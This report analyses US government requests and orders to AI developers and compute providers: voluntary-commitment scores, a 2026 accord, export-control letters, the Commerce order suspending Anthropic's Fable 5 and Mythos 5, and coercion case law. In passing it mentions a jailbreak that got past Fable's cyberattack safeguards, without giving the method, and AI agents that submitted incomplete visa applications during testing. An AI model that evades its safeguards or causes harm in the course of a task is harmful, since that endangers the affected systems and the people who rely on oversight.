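|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 33% | 33% | 67% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 34% |
| Marking AI-made content | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 86% | 86% | 71% | 86% | 64% |
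| Research on risks to society | 75% | 100% | 75% | 25% | 55% |
| Work on society's problems | 33% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 35% |
| All 30 indicators | 67% | 77% | 73% | 50% | 53% |

(The average for protecting model weights is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which the paper scores as zero in one place and 100% in another.)

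The low scores on model weights matter for compute providers because protecting a customer's model from theft is one of the main things an official might ask of them. Nvidia's zero means that the researchers found no published evidence of the practices they were looking for. It doesn't show that Nvidia is careless, since a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in detail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore fully keep any of the other seven and still score zero on it because it had published nothing.

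The scores can also be too high. Many companies got full credit for marking AI-made audio and images because they didn't make models that produce any. That commitment accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so these companies gained 13 percentage points without doing anything. Every company earned another point for belonging to a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute. The researchers gave credit for helpful steps even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for instance, got the point on protecting children for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

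So the 53% figure is evidence of how little the public could find out more than a year after most of the companies had signed. One can't read it as the share of promises they kept, or even as a minimum.

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed any company's behaviour. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies advertise that anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. If they're right, the White House mainly got companies to promise to continue what they were doing.

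The results on sharing information with the government are more encouraging, although only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point. They got it for their 2024 testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Those agreements gave a particular agency a specific task, and they outlasted the administration that had asked for them.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI, from rules for medical devices to an international inspection model borrowed from nuclear energy. Rost considers the voluntary commitments of leading AI developers the weakest design of the six, but also the one actually used for the most capable systems. He cautions that the ratings are one person's judgement, and that the commitments may be weak because the companies designed them that way, not because powerful AI is especially hard to govern.

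### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Nvidia and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary safety promises. According to Hindustan Times, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories included the largest seller of AI chips but only one of the three largest cloud companies.

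Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Each company agreed to four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and try to keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would check it again, and a board committee would receive the reports.

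This is an improvement on 2023, when the White House arranged no checking. But as Kumari pointed out in *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or specify one method of testing. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Financial auditing has a similar conflict of interest, but financial auditors follow professional standards and investors can sue them. The accord leaves the companies to agree on standards at later meetings.

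Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments define exactly what counts as compliance, fit each company's role in the supply chain, and let the public check the results. The accord does little of this. Its promises make sense for the few AI models Nvidia builds itself, but Nvidia's far larger role is supplying chips to everyone else. The four layers don't cover which customers it serves or what it should do if officials ask it to cut one off.

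The follow-up has mostly been organisational. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period, and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

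Jensen Huang, who had signed for Nvidia, resigned about six weeks after the ceremony. Nvidia still took part when the task force met the signatories on 3 December, so the company evidently considered itself at least morally bound.

That meeting produced the accord's first official deadlines, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted. They fall on 31 December and 31 January. The commitment on board committees is worded more softly. The companies "will aim to" have them meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement that Reuters reported.

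As of early December, there appears to be no published evidence that any company has carried out these plans because of the accord. It will be fairly easy to verify that the companies have hired auditors if they name the firms. The auditors' findings will be harder to learn, because none of the reported terms requires a company to publish them.

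## What legal authority does a government need in order to ask?

Officials can usually make a request without citing any statute. A government needs legal authority to change what somebody must or may do, and a request changes neither. President Trump, for example, needed no act of Congress to get six companies to sign the September accord, because he was only asking them for promises.

Two presidents' fights with the steel industry show the difference. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because no statute allowed the seizure. Ten years later, John F. Kennedy had no statutory power over steel prices, but he didn't need any to complain about them.

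Congress creates federal agencies, and they have only the powers it gives them, so they seem more constrained than presidents. But courts mostly enforce that limit against orders, rules and fines. If an agency informally asks a cloud company for something outside the agency's field, the company can refuse, and it has no order to challenge.

Congress can restrict informal requests. It is a crime for the president or White House staff to ask the tax authorities to audit a particular taxpayer. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that puts the same questions to ten or more companies needs clearance from the White House budget office, even if answering is voluntary. The office's rules presume that a questionnaire sent to most of an industry reaches ten, so the requirement can apply to chipmakers even though there are few of them. The Act covers only requests for information, so an official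 doesn't need this clearance to ask cloud companies to drop a customer.

### May a minister do whatever anyone may do?

British ministers have claimed a similar freedom since at least November 1945, when Sir Granville Ram, the government's chief drafter of legislation, advised in a memorandum that a minister may do anything the Crown can do unless a statute prevents it. The Crown has the legal capacities of an ordinary person, so lawyers came to summarise this "Ram doctrine" as the claim that ministers may do whatever any person may do. Under this doctrine, a minister may ask a cloud company to drop a customer because anyone may do so.

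One objection is that a minister who makes that call, unlike a private citizen, may also decide whether the company gets planning permission.

The Post Office, which then ran Britain's telephones, tapped the line of James Malone, an antiques dealer, for the police. In 1979 an English judge ruled that this was lawful because no law forbade it. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in 1984, holding that the law on tapping was too unclear to protect people's privacy. Parliament passed a statute the next year.

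British judges have also disagreed about the limits of the "Ram doctrine". In a 2008 case, Lord Justice Carnwath wrote that ministers may use their ordinary powers only for the public benefit and for identifiably governmental purposes, but another judge in the case doubted that the second limit existed. In 2013 the House of Lords Constitution Committee concluded that the phrase "Ram doctrine" misdescribed the law and that the government should stop using it.

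Even critics would mostly accept that a minister may make a bare request, but they worry about what else ministers might justify in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, tests companies' models by agreement and has no statutory power to demand them.

### The statutes in the background

A chip company that gets an informal request from the Commerce Department knows that the department could follow it with a legally binding one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require licences for particular items, destinations and users. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

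The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the president demand information about industry, and anyone who wilfully refuses can be imprisoned for up to a year.

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers to answer a voluntary questionnaire about stocks, orders and bottlenecks. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that she didn't want to do anything compulsory, but companies would leave her no choice if they didn't comply. TSMC and many others answered by the November deadline. Raimondo needed no statute to send the voluntary questionnaire, but the possibility of a mandatory questionnaire probably improved the response.

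President Biden used the same power in his 2023 executive order on AI to require companies to report on training runs and on the location and computing power of very large clusters. Critics thought this stretched a law about industrial production. Trump revoked the order before BIS had finished the detailed reporting rule, so the courts never decided whether the law allowed it.

The act's other relevant power lets officials bring competitors together to make voluntary agreements for national defence. Officials must find that there may be a direct threat to national defence or preparedness, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Participating firms get some protection from antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in August 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Nothing reported about the September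 accord suggests that the White House followed this procedure.

### How an is-informed letter works

An is-informed letter lets Commerce restrict one company's exports without writing a rule for everybody. The basic power is in the 2018 act, and BIS's regulations contain several versions for different dangers. The version Commerce used against Anthropic is section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence, and BIS sets out its terms. It works in four steps:

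1. Officials decide that certain exports carry an "unacceptable risk" of ending up with military intelligence in China, Russia or one of several other countries.
2. BIS informs the company that it needs a licence. It can publish the notice, but it can also send it to that company alone. Some neighbouring sections even let BIS give the notice orally, as long as it follows up in writing within two working days.
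3. The notice has to identify the exports that now need a licence. Nothing in the section obliges BIS to show its evidence, set an end date or hear the company first.
4. The company must stop those exports or apply for a licence. BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse.

An oral order is harder to tell from a request than a written one, because a phone call from an authorized BIS official can be binding before anything arrives in writing.

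Other departments have less say over these letters than over licences. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that an is-informed letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments (S&P Global, 2026). Those departments do review licence applications, so a company may need approval from all three, as well as Commerce, to make an export that Commerce alone chose to restrict.

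BIS has some good reasons to keep the letters private. Publishing one could reveal what intelligence agencies know about a buyer, or prompt the buyer to find another supplier. But competitors and customers then can't see what standard BIS applied. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls the letters an informal tool, which fairly describes how BIS issues them but not the consequences of ignoring one.

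BIS doesn't have to invite public comment before it sends a letter, and the letter is hard to challenge in court. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a company ask a court to overturn an agency decision that is arbitrary or poorly reasoned, but the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from that review. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, though the second claim is hard to prove. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company trying to get off a Commerce blacklist, because the company probably couldn't show a clear enough violation of the statute.

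The best-known letters went to chip designers. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia, citing the risk of military use. Nvidia is a listed company, so it told its investors within days, and warned that it could lose about $400 million of expected sales to China that quarter. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI250 chip. On 7 October BIS published a rule with comparable limits for the whole industry. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such letters as frequent precursors to public restrictions.

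### The letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer of these safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned of their report. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and rents it computing capacity, so a compute provider's research contributed to a government order against its own customer. A member of Congress asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He told her that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the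 risks.

The order may have begun as a request. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays an account by David Sacks, who by then had left his post as the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. If his account is accurate, this is the clearest known example of an AI developer refusing an informal request. Anthropic received the binding order within days of releasing the model. But Sacks was giving the government's side, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the episode a misunderstanding and doesn't mention such a request.

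Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), and shut off both models worldwide.

Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Both reports can be right, because that warning closely follows the wording of the regulation. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

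### Did Commerce have the power?

Lutnick cited two provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The first was section 744.22(b), the is-informed power over military intelligence. The second was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, which is part of the 2018 act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

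Rozenshtein thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework. Export rules cover technology as well as goods, and releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A model's weights fit this rule best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected some foreign employees and not ordinary users.

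Commerce could try to reach the users by arguing that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. An answer that explains how to build such a tool might therefore be an export. If Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably prevent those answers, Commerce could claim that it had to stop all foreign access. It could also point to distillation, in which a rival laboratory asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

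The main argument against the order is that using a model over the internet isn't an export. Mayer Brown notes that BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, fell outside its rules. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had power over remote access.

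*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which machines run. With enough effort, an engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner object code inside the United States as an export. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code controlled technology, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable an export. The essay also points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and not particular answers, so the argument about dangerous answers may not describe what he did.

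The order's scope is also questionable, because section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in the world. A defender could reply that a user in Canada might pass dangerous answers on to Russia, but that reasoning could justify restricting almost any export to anyone, which would make the list of countries rather pointless. Four members of the House also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817. The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't obviously excuse Commerce from a step in the export act itself.

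So Commerce had a reasonable claim over the weights and a much weaker one over ordinary customers. Commerce might still have won in court, because courts tend to defer to the government on national security, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautioned. A challenger would have had to show more than that BIS had probably misread its own rules.

The facts were also in dispute. Anthropic tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several of its own older ones, and reported that they could find the same software flaws and produce the same demonstration of an attack. How much this matters depends on what the government means by an unacceptable risk. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. The government could ask whether a model lets an adversary do something new, in which case Anthropic's tests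 are a strong defence. Or it could ask only whether the model has a dangerous capability, regardless of how many others have it. The second approach would cover nearly every frontier model, but there is a serious argument for it, since nobody can recall a capability once it has spread.

Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China gained access to Mythos. Such access would fit a provision about military intelligence much better than a jailbreak that Amazon discovered, but Anthropic said officials never raised the matter.

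Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June because its employees in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before any court is known to have ruled on his authority, so the limits of that authority remain untested.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic could, without a licence, provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the controls until 30 June, when he withdrew them for both models.

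*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also refused more harmless requests from people writing and fixing software. Anthropic added that CAISI, the government's testing centre, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That opinion makes the original order harder to understand, because Kessler had named CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses such risks. However, only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion is public.

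The withdrawal had conditions. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic committed to look for security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or if Anthropic didn't keep its commitments. He can do that with another letter, without needing a court to enforce the commitments. The promises of 2023, by contrast, set no consequence for companies that broke them.

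Anthropic announced a longer list of commitments itself:

- It would give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with technical staff to help test them.
- It would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse.
- It would set up teams for joint research, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
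- It would work with other developers on a voluntary security standard.

In April, some White House officials had worried that Anthropic's other customers would crowd out government users. Now the company was setting aside an undisclosed amount of computing capacity for the government, but for testing and research rather than agencies' everyday work. It described the list as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, so it isn't clear that officials asked for the capacity.

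Federal agencies usually need a statute to accept gifts, because gifts would let them do more than Congress had funded. The statute on cooperative research agreements lets federal laboratories accept a partner's equipment and services, so this requirement was probably not a serious obstacle. Still, an agency can need more legal authority to accept what it asked for than it needed to ask.

### The executive order on voluntary review

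Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order in which he disclaimed any plan to license AI models.

In May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies on the draft that allowed up to 90 days for review. According to The Information, the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI attended, along with cloud providers, chip companies, cybersecurity firms and banks. Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but, according to BGR, rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. There is no report of what, if anything, officials asked of the chip and cloud companies at the briefing.

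Trump signed a milder version on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before its public release.

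Trump cited no particular statute, only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws. He didn't need one, because he was instructing his own agencies and inviting everyone else to take part. He also wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

Lutnick still imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later. The disclaimer means only that the order itself creates no such power, and another clause preserves whatever authority the departments already had. Anthropic couldn't have enforced the disclaimer in court either, because the order, like most executive orders, gives outsiders no enforceable rights.

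At the July hearing, a congressman questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. The framework is voluntary in law, but Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the path in the order.

The agencies' 1 August deadline passed without a publicly confirmed framework, as Spencer Fane noted. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had pointed out that the order doesn't define a covered model or provide new funding, and that the framework wouldn't cover any major developer that declined to join.

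A related presidential memorandum of 5 June concerns compute providers more directly. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump told defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on data centre security, which could include joint testing and sharing information. Any of these officials may therefore contact a cloud company about its physical and network security.

### Who speaks for the government?

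A company that receives a request needs to know what the office behind it can do. By the autumn of 2026 these were the main offices:

| Office | Its part in dealing with AI and compute companies | Can it bind a company? |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Licenses exports and sends is-informed letters | Yes |
| CAISI | Tests models under voluntary agreements | No |
| NSA | Decides which models count as covered | Not under the June order |
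| Treasury | Helps design the voluntary framework and leads a clearinghouse for software flaws | Not under the June order, though it also runs financial sanctions |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Office of the National Cyber Director | Made the request about GPT-5.6's release | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal policy and advises the president | No |

The Super Intelligence Force, the newest of these, reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its three vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel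 office (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

No statute created the task force, and it has no known power to give companies orders, but Clayton has given instructions anyway. The New York Times had reported that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during testing. On 17 October Clayton said that officials had "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations patch their systems and to prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited no law that required Anthropic to do so. Anthropic may have wanted to help anyway, and it had strong reasons to after June.

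In the same interview, Clayton compared the government to a "cop on the beat". A police officer can arrest people, while the task force can only recommend or ask, although several of its members run departments with powers beyond that. The task force is considering whether AI developers should have to report security incidents to the government. Requiring this would take a new statute or an ambitious reading of an old one, such as the Defense Production Act.

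## When does a request become unlawful coercion?

Under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, an official may try to persuade a company to stop helping someone speak, but may not threaten the company to get the same result. A threat from a powerful official can look like a polite letter, and judges use three Supreme Court cases to tell the difference.

### Books, insurance and social media

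In 1956 Rhode Island's legislature created a commission to protect young people from obscene books. The commission couldn't ban a book or fine anybody, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable for anyone under 18, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions to the attorney general. The local police got copies, and an officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done in response. One wholesaler received at least 35 notices and returned the listed books to their publishers.

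Four of the publishers sued. Rhode Island answered that distributors were free to ignore the notices, which was legally true. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Court ruled 8–1 for the publishers, reasoning that people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution from public officers. The commission was suppressing books that no judge had found obscene. The ruling still allowed officials to advise distributors in good faith on how to obey the law.

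The commission had written to the distributor, but the publishers sued. An AI developer would be in the publishers' position if an official called its cloud company.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator with far more power. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that supervises insurers and banks. The agency was investigating illegal insurance sold through the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, after a school shooting in February 2018 she told executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that her agency would be lenient about other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the NRA, and Lloyd's then cut ties with the group.

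All nine justices agreed that, if the NRA's allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. They asked whether her conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress the NRA's speech. She allegedly offered Lloyd's leniency, but the threat was still clear enough. She remained free to criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law against it.

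In July 2025 a federal appeals court gave Vullo immunity from liability because, in its view, the law in 2018 hadn't clearly forbidden her from pressuring insurers, whose own business isn't speech. An official who did the same thing today would have a weaker claim to immunity.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users alleged that the White House, the FBI and health agencies had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3 without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, they had to show that a platform would probably restrict at least one of them again because of an official's actions. They couldn't, because the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had often started before officials contacted them. A developer that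 lost its chips would have similar difficulty proving that an official was responsible if its provider blamed a shortage.

### Persuasion or threat?

In Vullo's case the justices discussed four factors that appeals courts use, and treated them as a guide and not a complete list:

- The official's choice of words and tone.
- The official's power over the company. A licensing officer has more of it than a mayor.
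- Whether the company took the message as a threat. Internal emails can matter a great deal here.
- Whether the official mentioned bad consequences, even by implication.

Judges have to consider all of this together. The lower court in Vullo's case went wrong partly by taking each of her acts separately and finding an innocent explanation for each.

An official can coerce a company without having any regulatory power over it. In 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard asking them to stop processing payments for Backpage, a classified-advertising website with a section for adult services. He had no authority over either company, but he hinted that they might be liable for crimes connected with the site. Both cut it off within days. A federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop. This case is probably the closest precedent for a compute provider, because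 Dart was trying to silence a website by pressing companies to withdraw a service that, like providing compute, isn't speech.

App stores have come under similar pressure. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said that the Justice Department had contacted Apple "demanding" that it remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and that Apple had done so. Joshua Aaron, the app's developer, sued her and other officials that December. Bondi's statement is unusually good evidence for him, since most developers would have to guess whether officials had contacted the app store. But Google removed a similar app at about the same time and said that the department hadn't contacted it, which shows how a company can reach the same decision without being asked.

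### Are chips like ink and paper?

All of these cases concerned books, advocacy, advertisements or posts. If an official threatens a cloud company to stop a training run, the developer has to show that the threat was aimed at speech. It could argue as follows:

1. Computer code can be speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export rules on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.
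2. Training a model involves expressive choices. The developer decides what the model learns from, how it answers and what it refuses to discuss. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated choosing and arranging posts for a social-media feed as expression.
3. People have a right to receive what the model produces, as they have a right to receive books and foreign newspapers.
4. Government can't suppress speech by cutting off what the speaker needs to produce it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used.
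5. Developers need compute as newspapers need ink and paper, so withholding it to stop a model suppresses speech.

The first premise is fairly secure for code that people write and read, but a trained model consists of billions of numbers that nobody reads. Courts also allow more regulation of what code does than of what it communicates. The second premise is less certain. In the *Moody* case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a feed is still expression if its owner lets an AI tool decide what to show. The third premise came up in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. A federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she wasn't yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive information.

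The argument is stronger for offering a finished model than for training one, because a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 wanted to read its answers, while a half-trained model has no audience. The lack of an audience may not defeat the argument for training, however, since a half-printed newspaper has no audience either.

Withholding chips arguably regulates conduct rather than speech. The same chips can train a chatbot, design a drug or forecast the weather, and an official worried about cyberattacks may not care about the views expressed in a model's output. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. Minnesota lost its 1983 case over a tax on paper and ink because the tax singled out the press; an ordinary sales tax on ink would have been allowed.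 So a general limit on large training runs should be easier to defend than an official's phone call about one developer, though officials who rely on informal requests usually do single someone out.

The developer might still lose even if a court agrees that the restriction burdens speech. A restriction unrelated to what a speaker says can stand if it serves an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law forbidding app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok while a Chinese company controlled it. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, but accepted that Congress wanted to protect Americans' data. A government worried about cyberattacks would make much the same argument about chips.

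No court is known to have decided whether cutting off compute restricts speech. The argument that it does not seems stronger when the official is concerned about what the model can do, and weaker when the official dislikes what the model or its maker says. Objections to dangerous answers fall somewhere in between.

### What remains if chips are not speech

Even if compute is only equipment, a developer has other claims.

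The most useful claim is retaliation. The government may not punish a company for its speech by taking away something that isn't speech, such as a contract or a licence. A developer whose chief executive criticised the administration on television could bring this claim without showing that its training run was a form of speech.

The Fifth Amendment also guarantees due process. The government normally has to give a company notice and a chance to be heard before depriving it of property, or before branding it untrustworthy and shutting it out of its business. This protects the company less when the government only asks a cloud provider to act, because the provider, not the government, takes the chips away.

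A developer can also argue that officials went beyond their legal authority. For example, no statute lets an export official order an American cloud company to drop an American customer for giving offensive interviews. But a court will usually hear this argument only if there is a final agency action to review.

All three claims were at issue when Anthropic sued the Pentagon.

### What the Pentagon told its contractors

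Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both restrictions were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked the model.

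On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created mainly to guard against sabotage by hostile foreigners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

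On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that, effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

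Hegseth's post didn't mention chips or data centres, but renting someone a data centre is commercial activity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon and supply Anthropic. If they had taken the post literally, they would have had to drop either the Pentagon or Anthropic as a customer. If they had dropped Anthropic, it would have lost most of its computing power, a much harsher result than that of any request for 20,000 chips.

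The formal notices, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, were narrower. Hegseth made the designation under two procurement statutes, section 3252 of Title 10 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Section 3252 only let him exclude Anthropic from supplying certain national-security computer systems. A memo the next day required Pentagon departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and applied the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

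### How the suppliers answered

Microsoft said that its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that Claude could remain available to all its customers except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon soon said that their customers could also keep using Claude outside defence work. None of the three is known to have stopped renting computing capacity to Anthropic, and Anthropic's April deals with Amazon and Google added more capacity.

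They had good reasons to read the ban narrowly. The formal notice supported that reading, and Anthropic was too valuable to drop because of a social-media post. Amazon and Google had invested heavily in Anthropic, and in late 2025 it had committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic in California. In the parallel case in Washington, four technology trade associations did the same, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacity, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Filing through a trade association lets a government contractor object without putting its own name on the brief.

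Companies with less at stake were more cautious. Lin found that many defence contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude, and that more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner replaced Claude even in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### The California ruling

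Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

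The government argued that the dispute was about a contract, not speech. Lin answered by citing Vullo's case, in which the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument that pressure on business relationships involved only "nonexpressive activity". Amodei had spoken publicly on a matter of great public importance. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

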